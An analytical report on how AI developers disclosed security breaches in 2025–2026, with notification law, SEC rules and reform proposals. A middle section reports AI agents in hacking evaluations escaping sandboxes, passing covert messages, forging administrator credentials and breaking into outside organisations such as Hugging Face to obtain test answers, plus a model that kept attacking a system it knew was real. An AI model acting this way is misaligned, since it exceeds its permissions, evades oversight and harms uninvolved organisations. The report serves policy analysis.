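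Wiz made DeepSeek's exposure of chats public, though it had no duty to tell anyone. California's notification law probably didn't apply, since chats aren't on its list of personal data. Under the GDPR, DeepSeek may have had to tell a regulator if it could link the chats to people in the EU, but a report to the regulator would not have made the exposure public.

Researchers are good at finding this kind of mistake because they can test a company's public addresses without its help, but they usually can't tell who, if anyone, found it before them. According to Communications of the ACM, anyone from unsophisticated hobbyists to highly organised groups could have entered the database. The public therefore learned that DeepSeek had exposed the chats, but not whether anyone had copied them.

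### Suppliers and their customers

OpenAI used the analytics firm Mixpanel to study how people used the website for its API, the service that lets other companies build on its models. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel discovered on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had copied some of its data. Mixpanel told OpenAI it was investigating, and gave it the affected dataset on 25 November. OpenAI published its notice the next day and began contacting those affected. The data included names, email addresses, rough locations and account numbers, but no passwords or chats.

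California's law didn't apply because no passwords leaked. Under the GDPR, OpenAI probably had to tell a regulator, since its notice warned users that criminals might use the data to send them convincing fake messages. Neither law required a public post, but OpenAI was already writing to everyone affected, so the breach would have become public anyway.

OpenAI also had relatively little to lose from disclosure because the blame fell on Mixpanel. OpenAI stressed in its notice that this "was not a breach of OpenAI's systems" and announced that it had stopped using Mixpanel. Mixpanel had more reason to play down the attack. Paganini (2025) writes in *OpenAI data may have been exposed after a cyberattack* that Mixpanel tried to do so by saying the attack had affected a limited number of customers.

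OpenAI's first post described the affected people as API users. On 19 December, OpenAI added that they also included some ChatGPT users, such as people who had written to its help centre. OpenAI said it had notified those users at the same time as the rest, about three weeks before it mentioned them publicly.

The breach at Mercor involved more companies and much more sensitive data. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI models, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. In late March 2026, someone published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool. These versions stole login details from the systems that installed them, and Mercor was one of many companies affected. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by the law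 firm Hausfeld, cites a complaint that dates the intrusion to about 24 March. The complaint lists 211 gigabytes of candidates' records, including Social Security numbers, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data.

The thieves seem to have made the Mercor breach public. ClaimDepot, a website about compensation claims, says that someone advertised Mercor's data for sale on Telegram on 30 March. Mercor had confirmed the breach by 2 April.

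Mercor owed different things to the people and companies whose information it held:

- **The experts.** Mercor had to notify them if thieves had copied their Social Security numbers. It emailed its experts in early April to say it was investigating. It sent Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a formal notice also filed with Massachusetts, on 25 June.
- **The AI developers.** Only their contracts could require Mercor to tell them that thieves had copied information about how they train their models. Mercor said it was communicating directly with the groups affected, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*.
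- **The public.** Mercor published an account of the incident on the day of the formal notice. The developers had no evident duty to announce anything about their own losses.

Mercor sent the formal notice almost three months after the breach, well past California's 30-day limit. It may still have complied, because an unfinished investigation can justify delay and Mercor wrote that it had only just finished its investigation. The April email might also have counted as notice if it contained everything the law requires.

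The developers' response became public through the press. WIRED revealed that Meta had paused its work with Mercor, as TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) recounts, and Meta later confirmed this to The Wall Street Journal. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were also investigating. It describes the developers' training methods as possibly the industry's most closely guarded secrets. The breach put those methods at risk, but it triggered legal notice because of the experts' Social Security numbers, much as the pasted customer log triggered notice in the forum example.

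### Journalists

Four days before the Telegram post, Anthropic had an exposure similar to DeepSeek's. The Fortune article *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to the company's blog were open to anyone who knew how to request them. The system that stored material for Anthropic's website made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Quartz credits Nolan with finding the files, which two security researchers then assessed at Fortune's request.

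Many of the files were discarded images and banners, but one was a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, an unreleased model that Anthropic considered its most capable yet. Anthropic closed off the files on Thursday 26 March, the day Fortune contacted it, and Fortune published its report that night. In its first statement, Anthropic blamed "human error" in setting up the system and described the files as early drafts that did not involve customer data, its AI systems or its security architecture. Anthropic also confirmed that it was testing a new model.

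Drafts about a product are not personal data, so Anthropic had little to report to anyone. One image's title described an employee's "parental leave", but that was probably too minor to report even under the GDPR.

Days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding tool Claude Code, which Nolan (2026) reported on 31 March in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*. Copies spread on the code-sharing site GitHub, so Anthropic could not have kept this leak quiet. According to CPO Magazine, Anthropic told users that the leak had exposed no credentials or sensitive information.

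The Mythos case could easily have stayed secret. Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would give the model only to selected organisations, because it was good enough at hacking to be dangerous. A handful of people in a private online forum began using it the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed this on 21 April, citing documents and a person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. The person also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

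The forum's members look for information about unreleased models. One of them had permission to use Anthropic's systems through work for a contractor that evaluated its models. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which reproduces part of Bloomberg's report, says that the group then guessed where the model was, using details about Anthropic exposed in the Mercor breach. If so, details that Mercor's legal notices did not have to mention helped cause another breach within about two weeks.

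Bloomberg's source said the group wanted to play with new models and did not want to do damage. The group avoided cybersecurity prompts and stuck to tasks such as building simple websites so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The source added that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic first said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a supplier's systems. It said it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond that supplier or affected its own systems. Two days after Bloomberg's report, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that the group reportedly still had access. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

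Anthropic may not have known about the unauthorized access, so it isn't clear that it withheld anything. Jake Williams, a security analyst quoted in IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), believed that Anthropic had failed to detect the group. He argued that this would be "wildly irresponsible" if the model were as dangerous as the company's marketing implied. Anthropic's statement is consistent with his reading, but the company could have used the same words if it had already known.

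Anthropic probably had no duty to tell the public even if it knew. No personal data was reported stolen. The group had apparently used the model without copying its weights or hurting anyone, so California's law for AI developers didn't apply. Anthropic might have owed the EU a confidential report under its Code of Practice, but it could have argued that a few people building websites did not amount to a serious breach, or that the Code didn't yet cover a model in such a restricted release.

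Journalists need sources who are willing to talk, and this one had a source close to a group of enthusiasts. People who gain access to secret models as a hobby tend to want others to know about it.

### Intrusions that developers announced

OpenAI's conduct in the spring of 2026 suggests that AI developers don't always stay silent about breaches when they can. On 10 April, OpenAI announced in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that it had been affected by a malicious version of Axios, a tool that programs use to exchange data over the web. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*, attackers had taken over the account of one of the tool's lead developers in late March and used it to publish two malicious packages.

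OpenAI feared that the attackers might have obtained a signing certificate, which Macs use to check that an application comes from OpenAI. A criminal with the certificate could try to pass off a fake ChatGPT app as genuine. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its systems or altered its software, but it replaced the certificate and asked Mac users to update their apps by 8 May.

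A month later, a similar attack got further. On 11 May, attackers began publishing malicious versions of TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites. Sharma counts 84 such versions across 42 packages (*The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*). OpenAI published its account two days after the attack began.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the malware reached two employees' computers. The attackers then got into some of the internal source code repositories those employees could use and copied a limited number of credentials (passwords or software keys). OpenAI said they took no other information or code. The repositories also held the signing certificates for its Windows, Mac, iPhone and Android apps, so the company had to replace them. It isolated the two computers, changed the credentials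 and hired an outside firm to investigate. Mac users had until 12 June to update the apps.

OpenAI also disclosed in the post that, after the Axios attack, it had started to introduce settings that would have stopped this malware but had not yet applied them to the two computers. A company that wanted to disclose as little as possible could have left out this embarrassing detail.

The notification laws don't seem to have required either announcement. The attackers took no customer data, as far as OpenAI could tell, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI was in a similar legal position after the 2023 forum breach, which it did not disclose to the public at the time.

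OpenAI had practical reasons to disclose, however. It needed millions of people to update their apps, which might otherwise stop working when it cancelled the old certificates. It would have had to give them some reason, as Hugging Face did in 2024. Both attacks also came through shared software and were already public, so customers and reporters would have been asking which companies they had affected. And OpenAI could say that it had lost no intellectual property.

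These announcements disprove the strongest version of the claim, that AI developers never voluntarily disclose an intrusion. They are weaker evidence about whether OpenAI would disclose that someone had copied its research if users didn't need to act. The two cases also fit what Amir and colleagues found, that companies tend to announce their milder attacks, though OpenAI may have had no worse ones to announce.

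The TanStack attack also affected the French developer Mistral. The attackers uploaded tampered versions of the software packages that Mistral's customers use to connect to its models. The security firm Aikido warned of them within hours of its first alert about TanStack, according to Tom's Hardware. Mistral (2026) published an advisory on 12 May, the day the last of the packages were removed. Its investigation traced the problem to one developer's computer and found no effect on the company's infrastructure.

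A hacking group called TeamPCP then claimed to have taken far more. It offered about 450 of Mistral's code repositories for roughly $25,000 and threatened to publish them for free if nobody bought them. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* says the files included code for training and fine-tuning models. Mistral confirmed that attackers had tampered with its packages but said its core systems and user data were unaffected. Apostol, in *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach*, notes that Mistral did not confirm the code theft in its latest advisory.

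Customers who had installed a tampered package needed to know at once, and Mistral told them. Customers could not have done anything about stolen training code. If TeamPCP's claim was true, the code was the more valuable loss, and the public learned of it only because the thieves wanted a buyer. Mistral had signed the EU's Code too, so it might have had to send the AI Office a confidential report if it judged the breach serious and its models were involved.

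### Thieves who keep quiet

No breach that came to light in this period involved a spy who copied a developer's weights or research and kept them private. Each of the eight breaches had a feature that made it hard to hide, such as an open server, a thief looking for buyers or users who had to take action. A theft by a careful intruder inside a closed network would have none of these features.

The Mythos group shows that avoiding detection may take little care. According to the group's source, a few hobbyists used one of the world's most closely restricted models for two weeks and avoided attention by giving it dull tasks. Their access became public when somebody spoke to Bloomberg. A foreign intelligence service with the same access would have had no reason to talk to the press, and it could have hidden its work among ordinary requests in much the same way.

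David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random Discord group had got into Mythos, China had already done so too. He also estimated that thousands of people at the selected companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. Lindner is probably right that professionals could have used the same route as the amateurs, but he offered no evidence that any had. If they had, outside researchers scanning for open servers and reporters relying on tips would probably not have found out. Anthropic would have had to notice the breach and decide to tell someone.

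## Breaches caused by AI companies' own agents, July to November 2026

In July 2026, AI companies began to disclose breaches that their own agents had caused at other organisations. In an ordinary breach, the victim investigates its own systems and decides what to make public. When an agent breaks into another organisation's systems during a test, the AI company has a record of the agent's actions and often its written reasoning, but the victim may not know about the breach. Breach-notification laws place the main duty to notify on the company whose data got out, which can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. Those laws don't clearly require the AI company to warn the victim.

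### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) told users that an autonomous system of AI agents had entered part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack but did not know whose model the agents used. It informed law enforcement and advised users to replace their access keys. It was still checking whether the agents had reached customer data.

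The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards and was running them in an environment that should have had no internet access. The agents escaped it and searched other companies' systems for the answers to their test.

Sources differ on when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) dates their entry to the company's servers to 9 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts the break-in on 11 July, two days after the agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. The later date was a Saturday, which fits Hugging Face's description of an intrusion that spread over a weekend.

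OpenAI named itself as the source on 21 July, in a statement that credited its own security team with discovering the activity (OpenAI, 2026). That is only partly right. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. After reading Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI contacted the company to ask whether OpenAI had been affected. On 19 July, OpenAI found an attack on its own systems and began to investigate. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were the intruder.

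OpenAI published its statement a day later. By then the breach had been public for five days and Hugging Face had what it needed to identify OpenAI as responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret.

The first statement left out earlier warnings that no outsider could have known about. OpenAI acknowledged in August that in late May one of its teams had seen an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal system. Security staff fixed the flaws they found and rebuilt the system, and the tests resumed. The people leading that response didn't know how extensively the agents had been communicating.

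OpenAI first described the events of May and June in the Black Hat talk, and published its full technical report on 26 August, five weeks after its first statement. Fortune (2026) had reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding details, and that OpenAI had promised a report without giving a date. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that he had asked OpenAI to release redacted logs of what its agents did. Hugging Face had its own record of 17,000 events, but needed OpenAI's records to learn why the attack had happened.

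OpenAI let outsiders check its account. It worked with the security firm CrowdStrike. Two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report.

### Anthropic's review of its past tests

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic began searching its past hacking tests for similar cases. Its staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By 24 July they had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incident to April.

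The tests used an environment run by Irregular, a firm that tests models for several AI developers. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

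In the most serious incident, a model obtained credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic didn't specify what the rows contained. If they included personal data that notification laws cover, the people concerned might never have heard about the breach without Anthropic's review.

Anthropic's post included some unflattering details, including that its model Opus 4.7 kept attacking a system after recognising that it was real. But Anthropic also compared itself favourably with OpenAI, pointing out that it had found its incidents through its own review and that its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out of an isolated environment.

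Anthropic disclosed the breaches six days after discovering them and about three months after the earliest one, although it had the transcripts all along. Other developers may hold records of breaches that nobody has looked for.

### One testing firm, four developers

Irregular's faulty environment had affected other developers too. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website during Irregular's tests. Irregular had told OpenAI about the break-in on 29 July. The same post covered two improper actions by an OpenAI model in tests run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had informed OpenAI the day before and published its own account.

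Meta's case became public through the press. Mann reported it for The Information, citing unnamed sources, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. A Meta spokesperson then confirmed it, according to Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*.

The Record, a security news site, asked Irregular whether any other clients were affected. A spokesperson said that an investigation was under way and declined to give details, according to Martin (2026), *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, published on 7 August. By the middle of the month, Irregular had posted its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which says the firm had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". A reader would reasonably have concluded that no more affected clients would emerge.

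On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, also during Irregular's tests. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) credits The Wall Street Journal with the first report and quotes an Irregular spokesperson as saying that the firm had notified all the relevant developers in late July. Google had contacted the affected organisations. According to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026), it felt that the hacks did not require public disclosure.

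| Developer | Learned of its breach | Public learned | First revealed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 July, from its own review | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August | OpenAI |
| Meta | Late July, from Irregular | Early August | The Information |
| Google | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |

All four developers had used the same supplier and knew of their breaches by the end of July. Two announced them within a week, while the other two confirmed them only after journalists had the story. No law clearly required an announcement, so each company set its own timing.

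Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the breaches were largely one problem at one supplier, and so are better evidence of how developers manage suppliers than of what their models can do. They looked like separate failures because the news came in instalments. Irregular could have made the connection clear in early August by naming everyone involved, but its income comes from the developers it tests, and it said it had timed its post out of respect for their own processes.

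### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's other cases

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published in November. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

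It is unclear when OpenAI found the breach, so slow detection may account for some or all of the three months. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company's continuing review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". A slow review would explain a late discovery, but OpenAI may also have waited to report the breach after finding it.

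By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most of the cases happened in May or June, so they were at least three and a half months old by then.

Some of OpenAI's disclosures concerned its own users. Mills reports that its agents had leaked online 53 images from ChatGPT users. If any of those images identified people the GDPR protects, OpenAI may have had to tell a regulator. Such a leak fits existing notification laws much better than a break-in at someone else's website.

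Mills also reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The figure, which comes from unnamed sources, includes both successful and failed attempts, as well as tests in which the companies deliberately tried to make their models misbehave, so it is not a count of breaches. Most of the episodes had caused no known harm outside the companies.

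This kind of testing can easily produce a large number of incidents. Anthropic found that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it couldn't complete the task any other way. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts, possibly without affecting any outsider. In Anthropic's July review, only six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, involved a break-in at a real organisation. Irregular puts the rate in its advanced tests at less than one in 10,000.

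The tens of thousands of episodes may include breaches that the companies haven't yet recognised. Sources told Mills that many episodes had not become public because researchers were still examining them.

### Did state law cover the Hugging Face breach?

California's law for AI developers was already in force when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face. Soon after OpenAI's first statement, Arnold and Llerena examined whether the breach met the definition of a critical safety incident that California shares with New York and Illinois. Only the category for models that deceive their developer could apply, because the other three categories require actual harm. The deception category has three elements.

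The first element is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they might just have been using every available means to solve the task. In July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI later disclosed that the agents had forged administrator credentials on one of its own systems, which makes this element easier to establish.

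The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena thought this requirement was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and had not planned a real attack on another company.

Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which they thought would be the hardest element to satisfy. The ability to hack independently makes an agent more dangerous, but nearly every improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat. This breach caused limited financial damage and no injuries, so it was far less severe than an attack that might kill more than 50 people.

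OpenAI weakened that point a little in August, when it called the breach a "warning shot" and acknowledged that today's models could cause loss-of-control incidents. A regulator could have cited this as evidence of increased risk, but California officials decided that the breach did not meet the definition.

Arnold and Llerena object to this test's structure as well as its result. Whether a model deceived its developer, or revealed a greater danger, usually becomes clear only after an investigation. The law therefore requires a report only once the company knows these facts, although the report is what would prompt officials to ask about them.

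### Proposals for a wider duty

Arnold and Llerena would have companies report incidents that could change what governments or the public understand about the risks. These would be events that were unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security. Proof of deception would be sufficient to trigger a report but no longer necessary. They also want more information about unreleased models, which were the main cause of the Hugging Face breach. Agencies would gain the power to adjust the rules and investigate serious incidents, and could share their findings with other governments and vulnerable companies.

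Companies could object that broader reporting would be expensive and distract staff from containing an incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for most events, and a short initial notice followed by a full report for urgent ones. They propose clear confidentiality rules to address fears about trade secrets. They also point out that public discussion of the Hugging Face breach was useful, because employees of OpenAI and its competitors helped identify the important questions.

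A more serious objection is that companies might test less. A company that has to report what it finds in a risk assessment has a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for testing and let companies combine and anonymise some reports. Those requirements would help with future tests, but Anthropic found its breaches by reviewing old ones. Lawmakers who wanted more such reviews would have to require them too, or at least avoid punishing companies for what they find.

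These proposals mainly concern reports to governments. In the Medicare case the government was the victim, but a private company in the same position would need to hear from the AI developer, or from an agency that passed the report on quickly. A periodic report would usually arrive too late for the company to change its passwords or warn its users.

### The FTC's inquiry

In mid-October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection inquiry, which it had begun that summer without needing a new reporting law. CBS News reported, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

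A subpoena can reach incidents that a company never considered reportable, even if reporting rules define incidents narrowly. But the FTC is relying on its power over unfair and deceptive practices, which is hard to apply to these breaches. A company deceives consumers if it misleads them about something that matters to their choices, which can include making statements that mislead because they leave out a fact. If OpenAI had promised its users that its tests could not affect outsiders, the FTC could check that promise against what happened. It would be harder to argue that OpenAI deceived its customers simply by not telling them about a breach at another company. An unfair practice must cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid, but the known victims were mostly organisations.

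The FTC inquiry may influence disclosure more through the risks it creates for executives. Joseph Sullivan was convicted of obstructing a pending FTC investigation into Uber's data security by hiding a breach from it. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic now know that the FTC is investigating safety incidents at their companies. Anyone who deliberately hid a relevant breach from the agency would be much closer to Sullivan's position than OpenAI's executives were in 2023. The public may not benefit directly, since the FTC generally keeps the documents it collects in an investigation confidential.

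### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute the finding and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press covered the dispute that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

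Both accounts could be partly true. A company that gives an evaluator access to confidential material needs rules about what its staff may share, and an employee can break those rules while raising a genuine concern. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's response was fair without knowing what the three told METR.

California's protections for employees of AI developers don't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, so they might not have helped the researchers. To be protected, a researcher would have had to report to the government, even if METR understood the problem better.

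The dismissals matter for disclosure whoever is right, because employees are often the only people who could reveal a breach the company has kept quiet. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Remaining employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, including about breaches.

### Candour or fear of exposure

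Fear of exposure is enough to explain why OpenAI named itself in the Hugging Face case, because Hugging Face had already published a notice and had just helped OpenAI work out who was responsible. It explains less of what OpenAI published in August. Hugging Face could not have revealed that an OpenAI team had seen warning signs in May, or that OpenAI believed its existing monitoring, if it had been running on those tests, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI was under some pressure to be thorough because it had promised a report and knew that METR and Redwood would publish one, but it still disclosed a lot that critics could use against it.

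Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of candour. The two organisations it reached did not know about the breaches until it told them. If it had stayed silent, only its own staff or Irregular could have made them public. Contacting the victims created a risk of exposure that had barely existed before, so publishing three days later was partly a way to tell the story first.

But Google also contacted the organisations its model had broken into, and it said nothing in public for weeks. This suggests that the risk of victims talking is not enough by itself to make a company publish. Google may have thought an announcement would be less useful because Irregular's fault was already public. Irregular says several developers' models attacked the same organisation, so Anthropic might already have told one of Google's victims about the weakness.

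The timing also made disclosure easier for Anthropic. OpenAI had taken most of the criticism for a more alarming breach nine days earlier, and Anthropic could present its own findings as the result of a responsible review. Agent-caused breaches are also easier to admit than thefts in one respect, because the company has lost none of its secrets and the breach shows that its models are capable. In its July statement, OpenAI described the attack as "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited defenders to apply for access to its models. A theft of model weights would not advertise a company's models in this way, so a company's readiness to discuss its agents' break-ins is weak evidence that it would announce a theft.

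## The SEC's incident rule and the AI companies that came under it in 2026

When Google kept quiet about the three companies that Gemini had broken into, its parent company, Alphabet, already had to announce serious cybersecurity incidents within days. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted the rule requiring this on 26 July 2023 by three votes to two. The rule added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, which listed companies use to report important events between their regular financial reports. State offices and the EU's AI Office keep AI developers' incident reports confidential, but anyone can read a Form 8-K as soon as the company files it.

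The best-known AI startups were private when the rule took effect in December 2023, so it didn't apply to them. That changed in 2026, when SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Anthropic both listed their shares.

### What counts as an incident

The rule defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence, on or through a company's information systems, that jeopardises those systems or any information in them. "Any information" includes model weights, source code and research notes as well as customers' passwords, so the rule's definition is much broader than those in breach-notification laws. According to the law firm Gunderson Dettmer's guide to the rule, *SEC Adopts Mandatory Cybersecurity Disclosure Framework for Public Companies* (2023), the SEC wants companies to read the definition broadly.

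An incident can occur on systems the company doesn't own. If thieves copy a developer's weights from a cloud provider, or its training methods from a supplier such as Mercor, the developer has had an incident. The cloud provider may have had one too, and the SEC says that both companies, one, or neither might have to report it. The rule could therefore apply to a theft of OpenAI's secrets while OpenAI is private, if someone stole them from a listed cloud company's servers and the theft was important enough to that company's investors.

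The rule doesn't cover secrets leaked in conversation, because no information system is involved. It probably doesn't cover breaches caused by a developer's AI agents either, since the endangered information is on the victim's systems and not the developer's. That may be one reason Google felt no duty to announce Gemini's break-ins. OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI's own systems before they reached Hugging Face, and the attack on OpenAI would have counted as an incident if it had been a listed company.

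### Materiality and the four-day deadline

A company has to report an incident only if it is material. Under the Supreme Court's test, an incident is material if it is substantially likely to matter to a reasonable shareholder, or if news of it would make a significant difference to the "total mix" of information that investors have. When the consequences are uncertain, courts weigh both how likely they are and how large they would be.

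The SEC tells companies to consider more than immediate costs. Harm to a company's reputation, customer relationships or competitiveness can be material, as can the prospect of lawsuits or investigations. According to Gunderson Dettmer, the SEC also says companies should resolve doubts in favour of investors.

A company must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company has no fixed deadline for that decision, but must make it "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. It can't postpone a board committee's meeting to gain time, or wait until it knows the full extent of the breach.

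Suppose a listed developer discovers on Monday 1 March 2027 that someone has copied its weights. If it decides on Friday 12 March that the theft is material, it must file by Thursday 18 March. If it decides that the theft isn't material, it never has to file.

The US Attorney General can delay a filing by finding that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by another 30 days and, in extraordinary circumstances, by a final 60. The developer in the example could then stay silent until mid-July, or longer if the SEC granted a special exemption. Officials might want such a delay if a foreign government stole a leading model, but wanting to catch the thief would not be enough by itself to justify one.

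The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material impact on the company. The SEC dropped a proposal to require the date of discovery in every filing, so readers may not be able to tell how long the company took to decide that the incident was material. The company can leave out technical details that would hinder its response. If it doesn't have some of the required information when it files, it must add that information within four business days of learning it.

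A company that files late faces fairly mild consequences. It can still use a shorter form for selling new shares, and it has some protection against fraud claims over the delay. False statements are riskier. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the rule's first year, describes the case of Flagstar, a bank that suffered a cyberattack in 2021, before the rule existed. Flagstar told investors it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer information, but the SEC alleged that the bank had learned the day before that the attackers had copied customers' Social Security numbers. Flagstar paid $3.5 million to settle, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

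### Microsoft's report and the problem of size

Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have been subject to Item 1.05 from the start, and Microsoft reported an incident under it within weeks. On Friday 12 January 2024, Microsoft discovered that hackers had been getting into employees' email accounts since late November, including those of senior executives and of security and legal staff. It filed its report on 19 January, four business days later, and blamed a Russian state-sponsored group that it calls Midnight Blizzard. In March it added that the hackers had used information from the emails to get into, or try to get into, some of its source code repositories and internal systems.

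Breach-notification laws would not have required Microsoft to announce an intrusion into its source code, and it isn't clear that Item 1.05 did. Microsoft wrote in both reports that the breach had not materially affected its operations, and that it had not yet determined whether the breach was likely to materially affect its finances.

SEC staff soon discouraged this kind of cautious filing. In May 2024, the head of the division that reviews company filings advised companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found to be material. They could report others under Item 8.01, a voluntary part of the same form. Debevoise counts 17 companies using Item 1.05 in the five months before this statement and nine in the rest of 2024. Over the same periods, the number reporting breaches under Item 8.01 rose from six to 28. The statement doesn't seem to have reduced disclosure overall, but more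 companies were now reporting voluntarily.

Even companies that report an incident rarely describe its impact as material. Of the 26 that used Item 1.05 in roughly its first year, only nine ever identified a material impact, seven of them in their first report. About two-thirds of the 26 had their operations disrupted, and a disruption is easier to recognise and price than the theft of a secret.

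A breach can be serious without clearly reaching the threshold. Hackers stole records of calls and texts for nearly all of AT&T's customers. AT&T learned of the theft in April 2024, and the Justice Department twice approved delaying disclosure on national security or public safety grounds. In its July report, AT&T wrote that it had not yet determined whether the theft was reasonably likely to have a material impact on its finances. SEC staff then asked why it had filed under Item 1.05. AT&T argued that an incident could be material without having a material impact that it needed to describe, but the staff disagreed.

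A breach is less likely to be material at a large company because the same loss is a smaller share of the business. A $500 million loss from a theft is 10% of the value of a $5 billion company, but only about 0.03% of the value of a $1.5 trillion one. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% of profit is probably immaterial, although the SEC warns them not to rely on it alone. Microsoft made a profit of about $72 billion in the financial year before its breach, so its 5% threshold would have been $3.6 billion. Few breaches cost close to that much in repairs, legal fees and lost sales.

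Item 1.05 had been in force for almost three months when prosecutors charged Linwei Ding with stealing Google's secrets. If Alphabet assessed the theft under the new rule, it presumably decided the theft wasn't material to a company of its size.

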